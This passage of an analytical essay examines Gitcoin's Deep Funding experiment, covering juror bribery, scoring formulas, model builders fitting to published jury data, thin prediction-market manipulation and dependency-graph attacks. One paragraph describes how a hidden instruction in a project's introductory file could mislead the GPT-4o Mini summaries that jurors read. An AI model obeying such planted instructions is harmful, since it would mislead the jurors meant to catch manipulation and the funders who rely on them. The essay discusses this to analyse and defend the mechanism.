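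An attacker needs to bribe fewer people here than in a large vote, because one extreme multiplier can move a lot of money. Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends, which makes the jurors harder to find. But a juror who also trades can still bet on a project and then rate it highly.

To limit extreme answers, the market's organisers adopted Huber loss, a formula that penalises small disagreements by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so an answer far from all the others has less pull. Gasquez's *Deep Funding*, a critique by the winner of the GG23 contest, reports that the pilot still gave the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals a weight of 30%, which jurors themselves found unreasonable. Gasquez adds that the choice of formula has a very large effect on payouts and that nobody has set out a process for choosing it.

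Applicants can also influence jurors through the AI that jurors use. Niemerg's tool shows a summary of each project, which GPT-4o Mini wrote from an AI research report and an introductory file written by the project's owner. In Li and colleagues' test, a hidden instruction often misled the same model. Nobody has reported such an instruction in a Deep Funding repository, but one that worked there would mislead the jurors who are supposed to catch it.

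The tool also recommends an answer, based on weights that Gasquez had built. Niemerg told the model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors liked the help and were free to disagree. But if they follow the suggestions, any competing model that resembles Gasquez's will score well, even if it is wrong.

Niemerg proposes to address the shortage of jurors by requiring every funded project to supply at least one. Maintainers know their own field best, but they also have a stake in the result. A group of them could agree to rate one another's projects highly, as Gitcoin's project owners did when they traded donations.

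### Models that learn the jury

Yeung and colleagues recognise that jurors may be biased. If a project deserves a weight w and the jurors' average bias is b, traders who know the bias will push the price to w + b, because the market pays out according to the jurors' verdict. If traders can't know the bias, their best guess is w, and the market filters out the jurors' errors. This is the main reason for keeping the jurors secret.

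But model builders can learn a jury's habits from its past verdicts even when names stay hidden, and the organisers published 628 comparisons from the trial. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* (2026), a thread where builders explain their methods, one describes comparing a first model with the published jury data and then building a second version. Another builder's model got within 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a public evaluation file, a gap the builder attributed to rounding. That model had reproduced the file's answers, which doesn't show how well it would predict new verdicts, so the organisers hold back some comparisons for the final scoring.

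An entrant called collinsaondongu gives the clearest account of fitting a model to the scoring rule, also in that thread. The entrant scored 98 projects by hand and converted the scores s into weights:

weight = e^(s/T) ÷ (sum of e^(s/T) over all projects)

Lowering T widens the gaps between the projects' weights without changing their order. Two projects that score 100 and 92 get weights in a ratio of 1.3 to 1 when T is 35, and 7.4 to 1 when T is 4. The entrant's contest score improved each time they lowered T. At 4, Solidity had about 37% of all the weight, while the leading project in the market had 3.3%. Solidity's share would be $129,500 of GG24's pool.

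In the earlier contest, duemelin also chose to rely only on the competition's data and scoring formula, with no outside evidence about the projects (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*). This is a sensible way to win and breaks no rules. Entrants needed a write-up to win a prize, and duemelin's opens with "Of course. Here is a complete guide", apparently left over from a chatbot's reply.

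### Moving a thin market

By the time of the organisers' update, model builders had traded about $1,500 in markets meant to allocate $350,000. The project with the highest share, 3.3%, was due $11,550. Suppose jurors would score such a project's originality at 80%, so it should pass the other 20%, or $2,310, to its dependencies. Its owner can buy "UP" tokens, which pay $1 times the originality score, until their price reaches $1. If the market price sets the payout, the project then keeps the full $11,550.

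If the price rises evenly from 80 cents to $1 as the owner buys, each token costs 90 cents on average and pays back 80. The owner loses an average of 10 cents per token but still profits overall if moving the price takes fewer than 23,100 tokens, or about $20,800 of purchases.

The amount needed to move prices depends less on past trades than on liquidity, the money that the organisers put into the market for others to trade against. When liquidity is high, prices stay near the values that the opening model gave them, but when it is low, small trades swing them wildly. The organisers put in about $44,000 for the trial and got roughly $38,000 back. They admit that the amount of liquidity they choose has too much influence on the final weights.

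Their defence against manipulation is that it attracts opponents. If UP trades at 99 cents, a trader can buy the opposite token for 1 cent and collect 20 cents when jurors settle the question. The more a project overpays, the more its opponents earn, whereas a project that cheats in quadratic funding risks only its reputation. Gitcoin's rules for the round also let an evaluator's judgment replace the market price when the organisers suspect manipulation or the price is volatile.

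Both answers need time and attention. Gasquez warns that owners may buy at the last minute, before anyone can respond, and that good modellers may stay away because trading early matters more than having a good model. In Yeung and colleagues' design, bets on originality count only for projects that jurors evaluate. An owner whose project isn't evaluated keeps the extra funding and loses nothing on the manipulated tokens, because the tokens for other projects return the stake. The audit condition therefore applies here too. At the time of the update, jurors had made 50 originality judgments for 98 projects, so they could have checked at most about half. At that rate, manipulation is deterred only if the owner expects to lose at least $2,310 on the tokens when the project is checked. At a 5% rate, the expected loss must be nearly $44,000.

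Projects can also attack the map of dependencies by adding needless links or copying popular software. Yeung and colleagues propose requiring a bond from anyone who suggests a new link, to be forfeited if the link ranks below the top 128. Niemerg used an AI agent to search each project's code for signs that it used a listed dependency. The search cost $10 to $15 for all 98 projects. A fake library would have to get into a real project's working code to pass such a search.

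### Does it find the best projects?

Gasquez's most basic objection is that Deep Funding has no measure of success. A model can match the jurors, and a trader can profit from predicting them, without anybody knowing whether the money went to the right projects. He also asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects directly based on human comparisons, if they need a connected set of those anyway. The organisers argue that jurors can't cover thousands of dependencies, but this argument is stronger for the dependencies than for the 98 main projects.

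In 2026 Buterin praised the experiment for rewarding merit instead of spreading money evenly, and for using AI while leaving people in charge. But according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, he thought the design belonged to a "stable era". It assumes that a large community will agree to put its money into one mechanism, and he didn't think crypto governance could do that at the time. He encouraged Mehta to keep refining it, including the prediction-market version of the GG23 contest.

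In a comment below the retrospective, a forum participant asked whether any funder wanted simulated rounds. Mehta replied that funding had dried up, which made demand hard to test, and suggested producing several competing payout lists from which each funder could choose. Everyone would no longer have to accept one mechanism, but the final decision would return to whoever picks the list. Mehta concedes that the design still cannot stop organisers from picking the list that favours their associates.
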